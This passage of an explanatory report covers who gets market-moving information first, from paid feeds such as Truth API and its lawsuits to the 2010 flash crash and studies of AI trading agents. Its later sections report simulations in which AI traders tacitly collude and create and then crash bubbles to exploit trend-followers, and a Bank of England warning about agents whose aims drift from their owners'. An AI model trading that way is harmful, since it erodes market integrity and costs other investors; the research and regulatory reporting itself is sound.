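In response, the NCSC recommended moving market-sensitive documents to GOV.UK, the government's main website, which can hold a file back until a set time. The OBR has since adopted interim arrangements that use both GOV.UK and its own site (OBR, 2026). The Treasury, the OBR and the Bank of England have also worked on a plan for any future early release (HM Treasury, *Budget Information Security Review*, 2026). If a document did get out early, a quick official release of the whole text would at least end the advantage of those who had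 already found it.

### Which head starts the rules cover

Disclosure rules deal mainly with early access. They have much less effect once a document is public.

| Head start | What the rules do | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Early access | Ban selective disclosure, require prompt publication or set a release time | Leaks, theft, guessable addresses and the time allowed to correct an accident |
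| Faster delivery | Require a broad release; the SEC also promised to put filings on its website before sending them to subscribers | Differences in when each reader receives the document |
| Faster reading | Nothing directly | Differences between software, professional analysts and ordinary readers |
| Faster action | Nothing | Differences in how quickly traders can place an order |

Suppose a company publishes its results at 16:05 and the text reaches every investor in the same millisecond. The company has met its duty, but a simple program could extract the profit figure and trade almost immediately, while a person would still be reading the headline. When the SEC wrote the rule, it wanted analysts to keep profiting from persistence, knowledge and insight, and did not set out to remove every advantage of this kind. Faster reading can come from any of those qualities as well as from a better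 computer. How quickly a trader can act depends on their equipment and on how the exchange handles orders, so a company cannot equalise that speed by changing how it publishes.

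## May faster delivery of public announcements be sold?

US companies may generally sell faster delivery of public news, and trading firms have long paid for it. Thomson Reuters and Business Wire each dropped such a service after New York's attorney general intervened, so no court decided whether the services were legal. Judges may now have to rule on Truth API, a paid feed of President Donald Trump's social media posts. Its customers appear to receive posts a fraction of a second before the public does, but only after publication. That weakens the argument that trading on the feed is insider trading, but critics can still object that the president profits from official news.

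### A two-second lead on the Michigan survey

Every month, the University of Michigan asks US households about their finances and the economy. The resulting index of consumer sentiment can move share prices. From 2007, Thomson Reuters released the index in stages. High-speed traders who paid extra received it at 9:54:58, other subscribers at 9:55:00 and the public at 10:00.

In July 2013, Thomson Reuters suspended the two-second lead while New York's attorney general, Eric Schneiderman, investigated it. Ordinary subscribers still received the index five minutes before the public.

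In *Early Peek Advantage?*, Hu, Pan and Wang (2017) studied trading in share-index futures around these releases. Those who had paid for the early figure traded heavily as soon as it arrived, and prices absorbed the news in less than 200 milliseconds. Other subscribers, who saw the figure later, traded at prices that already fully reflected it. Hu and colleagues compared trading before and after the suspension and concluded that the two-second lead had caused the rapid adjustment.

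This weakens the criticism that the lead made later traders overpay. Suppose a futures contract trades at 1,600 and good news makes it worth 1,601. A high-speed trader buys at 1,600, and the price reaches 1,601 a fifth of a second later. An ordinary subscriber who buys at 9:55:00 pays 1,601, which is what the contract is worth. The loss falls on whoever sold at 1,600 because they had not yet updated their quote.

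Other investors may still pay indirectly through wider spreads. The result may also not apply to news that is harder to read than a single number. When subscribers received company filings more than 100 seconds early, part of the later price move reversed, which suggests late readers did trade at bad prices.

### Business Wire's direct feeds

The newswire Business Wire sent companies' press releases to all its subscribers at the same time, but high-speed traders with a direct feed could act on them sooner than people who waited for a news service to process and republish them. In February 2014, after discussions with Schneiderman, Business Wire stopped selling direct feeds to high-frequency traders.

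Schneiderman called such advantages "Insider Trading 2.0", although neither company's customers had obtained the news through a leak or theft. Both companies changed their services without a trial, so the cases do not establish that selling faster delivery is illegal. They do show that a state official can end a service by threatening a costly dispute.

### How Truth API reached the courts

Trump Media & Technology Group runs the social network Truth Social. Trump owns about 41% of the company through a trust of which he is the only beneficiary, and he often announces government decisions on the network first. These posts can move markets. Senator Mark Warner (2026) cited a 9.5% rise in the S&P 500 after a post about a pause in tariffs, and a fall of as much as 15% in oil prices after one about delaying attacks on Iran's energy infrastructure.

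On 16 July 2026, Trump Media announced Truth API, which sends posts from the ten most popular accounts on its social network straight to customers' computers, including those of the president, the vice-president and the White House. The service started on 1 August. It costs $100,000 a month, or $60,000 with a three-year commitment, according to The Intercept and Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Complaint* (2026).

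Trump Media said in August that it had more than ten customers, most of them high-frequency trading firms (Gibbs, 2026, *Trump ordered to reveal who is paying up to $100k for early*). That month, its chief executive, Kevin McGurn, told CNBC that the number was in the "mid-teens" (Sanders, 2026, *Trump admin says Truth Social paywall does not violate Constitution*). Fifteen customers would pay a total of $900,000 to $1.5 million a month.

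A trading firm could recover the fee quickly if the lead is useful. Suppose it trades $10 million after a post and the lead improves its return by 0.1%. It gains $10,000, so ten such posts cover a month at the full price. Warner points out that a firm has more reason to subscribe if its competitors do, and the same pressure makes firms buy faster connections to exchanges. But one Wall Street executive, who asked for anonymity for fear of retaliation, said in NPR's *For sale* (2026) that they and 200 friends in finance would stay away from the service.

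Democrats in Congress objected before the launch. On 28 July, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Adam Schiff wrote to the SEC, asking it to investigate whether the service broke securities law (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). The next day, House Financial Services Committee Democrats (2026) sent the SEC 14 questions and requests. The Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, also suggested that the service could face regulatory scrutiny, according to the Washington Examiner's *Ritchie Torres asks SEC to investigate Trump Media plan to monetize data*. The SEC declined to comment.

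Several groups then went to court:

- **12 August:** The Intercept, a news organisation, and Freedom of the Press Foundation, a non-profit, sued Trump, two aides and two White House offices in federal court in New York. On 31 August, they asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would apply while the case continued, according to Freedom of the Press Foundation (2026).
- **17 September:** American Oversight and Campaign for Accountability, two watchdog groups, filed a similar suit against the administration.
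- **21 September:** San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued Trump Media in a California state court, according to KQED's *San Francisco Sues Trump to Stop Early Access to Market-Moving Truth Social*.

On 2 November, the government's lawyers asked the New York court to dismiss the case brought by The Intercept and Freedom of the Press Foundation. They also asked it to delay discovery, the stage at which each side can demand evidence from the other and from third parties. Hoyt (2026) reports in *Trump can't be made to hand over records on Truth Social's new* that they argued a dismissal could make discovery unnecessary.

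Judge J. Paul Oetken allowed limited discovery on 24 November. The plaintiffs may seek records of how Truth API works, which media companies subscribe, and what Trump Media and the defendants have said to one another. According to Gibbs, the order does not specify whether the plaintiffs can also demand the names of trading firms. The first phase runs until 29 January 2027. Oetken left the request for an injunction pending, so Truth API remained on sale.

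### Do customers see posts before publication?

Trump Media announced that Truth API would offer "real-time access" to posts and said that the feed would be much faster than scraping, in which a program copies posts from the public website, Reuters reported. A company spokeswoman told NPR that customers receive "publicly available" data. Critics and many news reports instead say that Truth API sells "early access", which could mean that customers see posts before publication.

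The complaint begins by accusing Trump of charging for "advance access", but it then describes in detail a feed that delivers posts to customers faster than to the public. It does not allege that customers see drafts or queued posts, so on this evidence Truth API sells faster delivery.

The government's lawyers put subscribers' lead at about 50 milliseconds. Nobody reading posts on a phone would notice it, but it is 5,000 to 10,000 times the margin by which firms most often won races on the London Stock Exchange in 2015. Discovery could provide a better measurement. The lead could also grow if Trump Media slows down firms that collect posts without subscribing, for whom McGurn has promised to "create a lot of friction".

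The cause of the lead matters as well as its length. Truth Social could make a post available to everyone at noon, and customers would receive it first because their connection is faster. Or it could send the post to customers at noon and hold it back from everyone else for 50 milliseconds. In the second case, nobody else could see the post during that time, however good their equipment. House Financial Services Committee Democrats argue that a paid lead makes the information "functionally nonpublic" while it lasts. Their argument is much stronger if Trump Media delays the public version, but neither the company's announcement nor the complaint establishes whether it does.

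Some people see posts before publication. According to the complaint, Trump reportedly approves printed drafts, which the aide Natalie Harp then posts. The House Democrats asked the SEC which Trump Media staff can see posts in the queue. Anyone who traded on a draft would have a lead of minutes or hours, and would find it much harder to argue that the information was public.

Warner's letter cites a Reuters report that traders bet $500 million on the oil price just before the March 2026 post about Iran. That was more than four months before Truth API began, so the service cannot explain those trades. Their timing does not prove that anyone leaked the post either.

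### Is it insider trading?

An insider-trading case in the United States generally requires that the information was important to investors, that it was not public, and that somebody used it in breach of a duty. Many of the president's posts are clearly important to investors, so the dispute is about the other two requirements.

Renée Jones, a law professor and former senior SEC official, told NPR that Truth API appears to involve misappropriation, which means using confidential information in breach of a duty to whoever entrusted you with it. In her view, Trump breaches a duty of trust and confidence by giving some people the posts early. In *United States v. O'Hagan* (1997), a lawyer bought shares and options in a company after learning that a client of his firm planned to bid for it. The Supreme Court held that trading on a client's secret can be securities fraud.

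It is harder to say whom Truth API deceives. The lawyer in the 1997 case hid the trades from the firm and its client, and the court reasoned that telling them in advance would have prevented that deception. Trump Media openly advertises its feed, and the posts come from the president, who decides when to release them. Jones acknowledged that Trump's lawyers could make this argument.

The STOCK Act of 2012 may help to establish a duty. It confirms that the ban on insider trading covers members of Congress, the president and other federal officials, who owe a duty to the government and the public over non-public information they learn through their jobs. The Act would clearly matter if an official traded on an unpublished post. But it covers only non-public information, so it adds little if customers receive posts only after publication.

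House Financial Services Committee Democrats suggest that Trump Media could be liable for helping its customers break the law. That argument works only if the customers' trading is illegal. Representative Jamie Raskin (2026) points to a 2003 settlement of more than $10.3 million in a case about a consultant who told a Goldman Sachs executive and others about a Treasury policy change minutes before the Treasury announced it. The case is a close parallel only if Truth API's customers also receive posts before their release.

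Regulation Fair Disclosure restricts how companies disclose their own important information to investors, so it does not settle whether faster access to a post about tariffs may be sold. Such a post is a government announcement, even though it appears on a listed company's website. The House Democrats asked the SEC to tell Congress promptly if existing rules do not clearly cover a seller that is neither an exchange nor a company disclosing news about itself.

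### Is there a right to equal access?

The Intercept and Freedom of the Press Foundation argue that the First Amendment gives the press and public a right to receive the president's public statements on equal terms. In their view, the government needs a good reason to burden that right at all, even with a short delay, and helping the president's company make money is not one. Because their claim does not rest on securities law, they do not have to show that anybody traded illegally.

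They also argue that Trump's account is a public forum, a place the government has opened for public discussion, and that Truth API forces them to choose between funding Trump's company and getting the news late. Under the Fifth Amendment, they claim that the fee is unrelated to the cost of the service and that the government has no rational basis for favouring people who pay it.

A private company does not normally have these constitutional duties, so the plaintiffs must show that the government is responsible for the unequal access. Their evidence includes a 2024 agreement that requires Trump to post first on Truth Social and wait six hours before posting the same thing elsewhere. Trump may make exceptions for posts about government and politics but rarely does. Between 1 January and 8 August 2026, he posted more than 4,000 times on Truth Social, 160 times on his Meta account and 18 times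 on X.

The government's lawyers reply that the Constitution doesn't guarantee "real-time access" to what a president says, and that presidents may choose where to speak. Otherwise, they argue, anyone who had to buy a newspaper to read an official's exclusive interview could sue. They add that people without internet access or a television would not hear announcements immediately even if Truth API closed. They also say that an order against only the aides would achieve nothing, because Trump could keep posting without them.

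The plaintiffs may struggle to show that a 50-millisecond lead harms their journalism, because it helps a trading program more than a reporter. The Intercept says it loses readers, subscriptions and donations when competitors publish first, but a lead that short would seldom decide which reporter finishes a story first. The plaintiffs' objection about old posts is more concrete. Freedom of the Press Foundation keeps a database of Trump's attacks on the press, including posts he later deleted or changed. Truth API includes an archive going back to 2022, and the complaint says outsiders will have to subscribe to see deleted or altered posts.

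San Francisco's case avoids some of these difficulties because it targets the company. California's unfair competition law covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, so Chiu may be able to argue that the service is unfair even if it breaks no securities law. Chiu has asked the court to ban Truth API and any similar service, and to award damages.

### What makes an official announcement different?

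Fortune (2026) reported that McGurn called the sale of real-time public data a "well-established business practice." Critics accept that the practice is common. Raskin, for example, wrote that financial firms routinely pay for faster data from X and Reddit, but considered that ethically dubious too.

News terminal companies charge for reporting, analysis and delivery that they have paid for. If nobody could sell an exclusive story, fewer reporters would look for one. This reasoning does not justify charging for faster access to a government decision, because officials would make and announce the decision without subscribers' money.

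Exchanges also sell direct feeds of their prices, but US rules forbid them from sending data to direct-feed subscribers before sending it to the central processor for the consolidated feed. In 2012, the New York Stock Exchange paid a $5 million penalty to settle SEC charges that it had done so. The rules do allow data sent at the same time to arrive at different times.

| Service | Source of the information | Lead | Outcome |
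|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan survey | A university | 2 seconds over other subscribers | Thomson Reuters suspended it |
| Business Wire's direct feeds | Companies | Depended on how others received the news | Business Wire stopped selling them to high-frequency traders |
| SEC filings feed, 2014 | Companies and their executives | Median of 26 seconds | The SEC promised to publish on its website first |
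| Exchanges' direct feeds | Exchanges | About 1 millisecond in 2015–16 | Lawful if the exchange does not send them first |
| Truth API | The president and other officials | About 50 milliseconds, according to the government | On sale, with lawsuits pending |

The closest comparison is the SEC filings feed, because the government was responsible for making the filings public. The SEC chose to put public readers first, although nobody had shown that subscribers were breaking the law. Warner makes a similar point about official news in general, which the government almost always releases free to everyone.

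Truth API also gives the official who makes the announcements a financial interest in selling them. The complaint cites an 1888 Supreme Court decision, *Banks v. Manchester*, which held that judges could not own copyright in their opinions because officials have no property in their official work. If the same principle applies to a president's announcements, Trump's stake in the company is a problem even with a lead of only a millisecond. Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee add that the company could earn more if Trump's posts move markets more, which gives him a reason to make them more dramatic.

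Trump's financial interest and the unequal access are separate issues, and resolving one would not by itself resolve the other. The New York plaintiffs want the court to stop officials from posting government news exclusively on Truth Social while the platform sells a faster feed. Officials could comply with such an order by publishing each announcement on a free government feed at the same moment as on Truth Social. Trading firms would then have little reason to pay for Truth API.

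## Can machines that react to the same news crash a market?

Automated traders can help move a whole market by several per cent within minutes, even when there is no news or the news is false. In the best-known recent cases, prices recovered almost as quickly, but anyone who traded at the worst moment could lose money. In laboratory tests, agents built on language models follow the crowd less often than people do. But extra instructions can reverse that result, and simulated traders using another kind of AI have learned to act together without any agreement.

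### The flash crash, minute by minute

On 6 May 2010, US shares were already falling because investors worried about Greek government debt. Much of the trading took place in the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 index. Early that morning, traders had posted orders to buy almost $6 billion of E-minis, but by 14:30 in New York only $2.65 billion remained. Staff of the SEC and the CFTC reconstructed what followed in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*.

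| New York time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:32 | A mutual fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 14:32 to 14:41 | High-frequency traders buy some of the first contracts and build up a holding of about 3,300 |
| 14:41 to 14:44 | They sell about 2,000 of these, and the price falls 3% |
| 14:45:13 to 14:45:27 | They trade more than 27,000 contracts, mostly with one another, but buy only about 200 more than they sell |
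| 14:45:28 | CME, the Chicago exchange, pauses trading for five seconds |
| 14:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and starts to recover |
| 15:08 | The E-mini is back near its price before the crash |

The fund company had set its program to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. That normally keeps a large order from overwhelming a market, because a busy market usually has plenty of buyers. But volume also rises when fast traders pass the same contracts back and forth. If 10,000 contracts change hands in a minute, the program sells 900 in the next. If fast traders double the volume by trading with one another, it sells 1,800, even though no new buyers have arrived. The program finished in about 20 minutes, while an earlier one of similar size had taken more than five hours.

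The exchange's computer stopped matching orders for five seconds when it detected that the next trades would push the price down too far. By then, less than 1% of the morning's buying orders remained. Five seconds is a long time for a high-frequency trader, and the pause gave buyers time to post new orders.

The trouble then spread to individual shares. Many market makers' systems stopped automatically when prices moved beyond preset limits, so that staff could check whether the data were correct. With those quotes gone, some orders were filled at placeholder prices that nobody had expected to trade at. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture briefly fell from about $40 to one cent. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were made at prices at least 60% away from their 14:40 values, and the exchanges later cancelled them. Even so, more than 98% of the shares traded between 14:40 and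 15:00 sold within 10% of their 14:40 price.

### What caused it?

*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle, Samadi and Tuzun, 2017) uses exchange records that identify the account behind every E-mini trade. It classes 16 of the more than 15,000 accounts active on the day of the crash as high-frequency traders. These accounts normally held small positions for short periods, and they kept trading the same way as the price collapsed. The paper concludes that high-frequency traders did not set off the crash.

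But these traders did not stop the crash either. They never held more than a few thousand contracts at once, and stopping it would have required someone to hold far more. According to the official findings, investors reducing their holdings sold over 80,000 contracts on balance between 14:32 and 14:45, while those adding to their holdings bought only about 50,000. Kirilenko and colleagues also found that high-frequency traders often bought or sold the last contracts available at a price just before it changed. In calm markets this slightly speeds up price changes, but during a crash it uses up orders that slower traders need.

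The role of the fund company's program is still disputed. CME pointed out that the program made up less than 9% of trading while it ran, and that more than half of its sales came as the market was rising again. Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2011) argued in *The Microstructure of the "Flash Crash"* that orders had been growing more one-sided for hours, which made it riskier for market makers to keep quoting.

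In 2015, US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, with placing large sell orders in the E-mini and cancelling them before anyone could accept them. He later pleaded guilty to this practice, known as spoofing. On the day of the crash, his orders at times made up 20% to 29% of all displayed sell orders, but he switched off the program placing them at 14:40, before the steepest fall. *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2017) examined the whole order book and judged it highly unlikely that the spoofing caused the crash. It found the data consistent with the official explanation, a large and hasty sale in an already nervous market.

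According to all these accounts, no single announcement set off the fall. The machines reacted to prices and volumes, which other machines helped produce.

### Two false reports

At 13:07 on 23 April 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to falsely report that two explosions at the White House had injured President Barack Obama. The S&P 500 fell about 0.9% in roughly three minutes, which took $136 billion off the value of its companies. The AP and the White House quickly denied the report, and the index had recovered by about 13:13.

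The second false report caused a much larger move. On the morning of 7 April 2025, share prices were falling because of new US tariffs. An interviewer on Fox News asked Kevin Hassett, President Trump's economic adviser, about a 90-day pause in the tariffs, and Hassett replied that the president would decide. Shortly after 10:10, a headline spread on X claiming Hassett had said Trump was considering a pause for every country except China. The S&P 500, down as much as 4.7% earlier that morning, was up 3.4% on the day by about 10:18. The White House called the report fake, and the index was falling again well before 11:00.

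Trading on a headline like this before checking it can be profitable. Suppose a real pause would raise the index by 6%, and a fast program can buy when it has risen only 1%. The program gains about 5% if the headline is true and loses about 1% if it is false, so buying is profitable on average if the headline has more than a one-in-six chance of being true. Someone who takes a minute to check might have to buy after a 5% rise. They would then stand to gain 1% or lose 5%, and would need the chance to be more than five in six.

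A fast trader can profit even from a false headline by buying in the first minute and selling in the fifth to slower traders, who then take the loss.

Checking for a second source would not have helped much in 2025. CNBC broadcast the headline, and Reuters then published it citing CNBC, so a program that required two reputable outlets would have found two repeating the same unconfirmed claim. Two days later Trump did announce a tariff pause and the S&P 500 rose 9.5%, so a trader who had dismissed the idea as absurd would also have been wrong.

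Public records do not show how much of the trading in either case came from programs. Prices moved too quickly for most people to have read the news and placed an order, but fast traders could have been reacting only to the price.

### Do AI agents follow the crowd?

Traders can herd because they copy one another or because they follow the same signal or method. Most laboratory research is about copying. In a 2009 experiment by Cipriani and Guarino, 32 finance professionals traded an imaginary asset. Hansen and Lee, who work in the US Federal Reserve system, repeated this experiment with AI agents instead of professionals in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2026), and averaged the results from four language models.

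In the main version, the asset is worth 50 unless an event changes its value to 0 or 100. An event has a 15% chance of happening. If it happens, nearly all traders receive a private signal, which points in the right direction 70% of the time. They trade one after another and can see all earlier trades. A market maker updates the price after each trade but does not know whether an event has happened.

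Copying can be sensible in this game. Suppose the first six decisions are buy, buy, sell, no trade, buy and buy. The market maker knows that most trades come from people with no information, so it raises the price only to 62. A trader with a signal knows that an event has occurred and that the earlier buyers probably had signals too. For that trader, the asset is worth 96 on average after a good signal and 83 after a bad one. Both values are well above 62, so the trader should buy even with a bad signal.

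The language models missed this. In the same situation, Claude 3.7 Sonnet valued the asset at 70 after a good signal and 30 after a bad one, because it used the accuracy of its own signal and ignored the earlier trades. Hansen and Lee then gave the models extra guidance on making the most profitable decision, which changed the results completely.

| Decision | Finance professionals | Language models | Models with extra guidance |
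|---|---|---|---|
| Follow own signal | 50.9% | 97.4% | 18.7% |
| Follow the crowd whatever the signal | 6.2% | 0% | 47.4% |
| Trade against the crowd whatever the signal | 2.4% | 0% | 6.6% |
| Never trade | 16.5% | 0% | 0% |

The remaining decisions were mostly mixed, such as buying on a good signal but doing nothing on a bad one. The guided models' average expected profit was almost four times as high as before. A trading firm would have good reason to give its agents similar guidance, so the last column may show how commercial agents would behave better than the column before it does.

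Profitable copying usually moves the price towards the asset's true value. Before the next signal arrives, however, the asset in the example still has about an 8% chance of being worthless. If everyone keeps buying, the price rises even if the asset is worthless, and later trades contain little new information that could correct it.

The models also reacted to wording. When green meant good news and red meant bad, they followed their signals 98.5% of the time. When Hansen and Lee swapped the colours, the rate fell to 50.8%, and in a quarter of decisions the models bought on bad news and sold on good. Agents that share such a habit could make the same mistake together without copying one another.

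The experiment cannot measure that danger well because each trader gets a separate signal, while real agents often read the same announcement. Suppose 100 agents each have a 10% chance of misreading it as bad news. If their mistakes are unrelated, about ten will sell, and others can easily buy the shares. If all 100 rely on a model that gives them the same reading, there is a 90% chance that none will sell and a 10% chance that all will. EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026) reports that Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr warned in November 2026 about traders using a few models trained on overlapping data.

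Agents built on the same model do not always make the same trades. In Wang's tests, two runs of one model could end with quite different returns, while agents built on different models mostly made the same bet before earnings announcements. Counting the firms that use each model would therefore give only a rough measure of how similarly their agents trade.

### When every investor heads for the exit

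Herding matters most when one investor's sale leaves those who stay worse off. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, simulated a mutual fund whose investors could stay or withdraw their money. A weak fund would fail whatever they did, and a strong one could repay everyone. A fund in between would survive if the investors stayed but fail if they all left.

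Some of the simulated investors used language models, and others used Q-learning, a simple method that learns by trial and error. A Q-learning agent keeps a table with an estimated payoff for each action in each situation. It usually chooses the action with the highest estimate, occasionally tries another, and updates the table with the result.

The Q-learning investors all withdrew, even from strong funds. Suppose withdrawing always pays 60, while staying pays 100 nine times in ten and nothing the tenth time. Staying is better on average, but an agent that gets nothing early may lower its estimate for staying below 60. It then withdraws nearly every time, so it seldom collects the evidence that would correct the estimate. Anand and colleagues call this the hot stove effect, after a cat that burns itself on a hot stove and then avoids even cold ones.

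The language models never withdrew from a strong fund. But in the middle range, identical models with identical instructions predicted differently what the others would do, and so chose differently. Giving each model a slightly inaccurate private estimate of the fund's health made their choices consistent. The same change made no difference to the Q-learning investors.

The AI's training method mattered as much as the fund's condition, so an investor who knew only that AI held most of a fund's shares could not tell whether a run was likely.

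### Trading together without agreement

AI traders can also gain by trading less aggressively. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) studies speculators that receive private information about an asset's value and use reinforcement learning, which means they learn from rewards. These speculators earned more than they should have under competition, without communicating or intending to cooperate.

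In an invented example, two traders know that a share is worth $10 more than its price, and every thousand shares they buy raise the price by $1. If they compete, each does best to buy about 3,300 shares. Together they raise the price by $6.67, and each earns about $11,100. If each buys only 2,500 shares, each earns $12,500, but the price rises by only $5, so it reflects half of the news instead of two-thirds.

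Each trader could do better still by buying more while the other holds back, so something has to deter them. Goldstein (2026) describes two ways in which the simulated traders came to hold back. When others did little random trading, the traders learned to treat an unusually large price move as a sign that a rival had traded too much, and responded by trading aggressively themselves. When others did a lot of random trading, a few unlucky losses led the traders to abandon aggressive strategies. Goldstein calls the first "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity". The second resembles the hot stove effect, except that the traders profit from their mistake.

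Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, so it cannot occur without agreement or intent. This is a serious problem for prosecutors, but it does not change the economic result that trading became more expensive and prices less informative in the simulations.

In a later paper, *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026), the AI traders plan ahead and exploit trend-followers, who buy because a price has risen and sell because it has fallen. Suppose two AI traders buy a $100 share until it reaches $103. Trend-followers push it to $110, and the AI traders then sell to them on the way down. This plan is hard to sustain because each AI trader would like to sell first at $110, and if one spoils the bubble before it grows large, the other has little way to punish it. When there was a lot of trend-following,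 the simulated traders overcame both difficulties without communicating and settled on strategies that created bubbles and then crashed them.

Such simulations show what an algorithm can learn, but not how often real traders learn it. Simulated traders can practise against the same few opponents under fixed rules, while real competitors come and go and change their methods. Goldstein argues that one advantage of experimenting on algorithms rather than people is that the experiment can test the kind of trader that will operate in the market. That holds only if firms use algorithms like those tested and train them in a similar way. Goldstein also reports early theoretical work in which people still have an advantage over AI traders in many cases.

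The language models tested by Hansen and Lee date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may notice what earlier trades reveal. Their game also did not account for decision time. A language model that needs seconds or minutes to decide could not have joined the fast traders who traded contracts with one another in May 2010. But it could easily have done what the fund company did, by starting a large sale and leaving ordinary code to carry it out.

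### The Bank of England's warnings

The Bank of England has studied these risks more openly than most central banks. In October 2025, Jonathan Hall, an outside member of its Financial Policy Committee, told Parliament that the Bank did not yet see a systemic risk from AI in markets but that herding could become one, as Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. Parliament's Treasury Committee later accused the Bank of waiting to see what happened. Deputy governor Sarah Breeden replied in April 2026 that the Bank was already planning to test whether AI agents would herd and deepen a sell-off, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

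In a June speech, *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) said that trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly. If agents respond in the same way to the same trigger, they could make a market fall worse, especially if their aims have drifted from those their owners set. A regulator would then need to know how the agents behave together, which checking each firm's model separately would not reveal.

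The Bank is working on this with Germany's Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes a simulated market in which language models manage portfolios alongside managers that follow fixed rules. Researchers can vary the information and constraints to see what makes the models' choices more alike. The project was still running in June and had published no results. Breeden suggested it could also test remedies, such as switches that stop trading across the market or goals for agents that include the public interest.

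*Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports Hall's warning in November that AI trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the market's supply of buyers and sellers. Two weeks after that warning, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) noted that AI agents had become more sophisticated since July, and that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control them, both individually and in groups.

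Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the committee still considers the use of agents in the most important financial functions limited, but wants safeguards to grow as firms give agents more authority. In an October survey by the Bank and the FCA, 80% of the firms that answered in full used agents to support human decisions, 46% used agents that could act within set restrictions, 22% used agents with conditional autonomy and 2% used agents with broad autonomy. The survey covered financial services generally, so the share of trading desks with autonomous agents may differ.

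These warnings are forecasts. The Bank has not identified a crash that AI agents caused, but such a crash would be hard to identify from ordinary market data, which do not show whether a person, fixed code or a language model made a trading decision.

### Trading halts, price limits and kill switches

The flash crash led US regulators to strengthen their rules for halting trading. The crash had not triggered the market-wide halt then in force, which required a 10% drop in the Dow Jones index. Trading in all US shares now stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13%. A 20% fall ends trading for the day. The 7% and 13% halts do not apply in the last 35 minutes of trading.

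Individual shares also have price limits. Shares in most large companies may not trade more than 5% above or below their average price over the previous five minutes, a rule that would have prevented anyone from buying Accenture for one cent. If the market stays at the limit for 15 seconds, trading in the share stops for at least five minutes.

The market-wide halt stopped trading four times in March 2020, when the pandemic reached the United States. It gave investors time to take in the news, but on some of those days the market fell further after reopening because the bad news was real. A halt works best against a fall that has no lasting cause, like the one in 2010.

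Neither false report would have triggered a market-wide halt. The fall in 2013 was far too small, and the 2025 report sent prices up, while only falls trigger the halt. Lower thresholds would halt trading after more false reports, but also on ordinary bad days.

Halts can also frighten people into selling sooner. In January 2016, China introduced a 15-minute halt after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. On 7 January, prices hit both limits within half an hour of the opening, and regulators suspended the system that evening. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing, 2024) shows how this can happen. As the price approaches the limit, investors sell immediately because they fear being unable to sell later, which makes the halt more likely. A wide gap between the thresholds, as in the United States, leaves more room for prices to settle after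 the first halt.

Halting trading in one security can make others harder to price. On 24 August 2015, a sharp fall in prices at the opening led to 1,278 trading halts in 471 US shares and exchange-traded funds. A fund that holds shares in 500 companies is difficult to value when some of those shares have stopped trading. Market makers therefore offered worse prices for the funds or withdrew, and the funds' prices fell further than those of the shares they held.

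A kill switch cancels a single trader's or firm's open orders and blocks new ones, while the rest of the market keeps trading. The brokerage Knight Capital showed the need for one on 1 August 2012, when it installed faulty software. While handling 212 customer orders, its system made more than four million trades in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. Staff could not find the fault, and one attempted repair made it worse. A switch set to cut off the system at a loss of $10 million would have stopped the trading even though nobody understood the fault.

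Limits on the size of orders can prevent such losses. In May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but entered an order for $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it. The rest went to an algorithm that sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the order, and European share prices briefly dropped. The trader had been able to dismiss a pop-up warning, whereas the fixed limit blocked part of the order automatically.

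An AI agent's kill switch has to sit outside the language model, because a switch inside it may not act until the model finishes writing. A separate program can monitor the agent's losses and orders and cut its connection within milliseconds.

Kill switches can still cause harm if many firms' switches trip together. In 2010, market makers' automatic pauses protected each firm from trading on bad data but also removed the buyers that other investors needed. AI agents with the same loss limit could all stop buying at once. Firms could reduce this risk by cutting an agent's order size in stages, or by letting it place only orders that shrink its positions.

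The length of a pause matters too. Five seconds was enough for the fast traders of 2010, but an agent that deliberates for four minutes would still be using pre-halt prices when trading resumed. A longer pause would let slower agents and people catch up, though people may not understand what the agents are about to do. Brunnermeier (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, expects that gap in understanding to grow and proposes dividing markets into segments so that people can still run some of them if AI trading fails in others.

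## Do AI systems widen or narrow the gap in who learns things first?

AI systems have probably helped small investors understand company news, but they may have helped professional investors more. Trading in US shares fell when ChatGPT went offline. Studies differ on which group benefits more from ChatGPT. Stronger models, live data and large numbers of agents cost money, so gaps could remain even if everyone has a basic AI assistant.

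### How to measure the gap

Suppose 100 people are waiting for a housing office to announce new flats. An alert service tells 80 of them after 1 hour, and the other 20 find out from a notice board after 10 hours, so the average delay is 2.8 hours. If AI agents cut the first group's delay to 6 minutes, the average falls to 2.08 hours, although the other 20 still wait 10 hours. Telling those 20 after 6.4 hours instead of 10 would have lowered the average by the same amount.

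| | Average delay | Slower group's delay | Faster group's head start | Ratio of delays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 2.8 hours | 10 hours | 9 hours | 10 |
| Faster group hears after 6 minutes | 2.08 hours | 10 hours | 9.9 hours | 100 |
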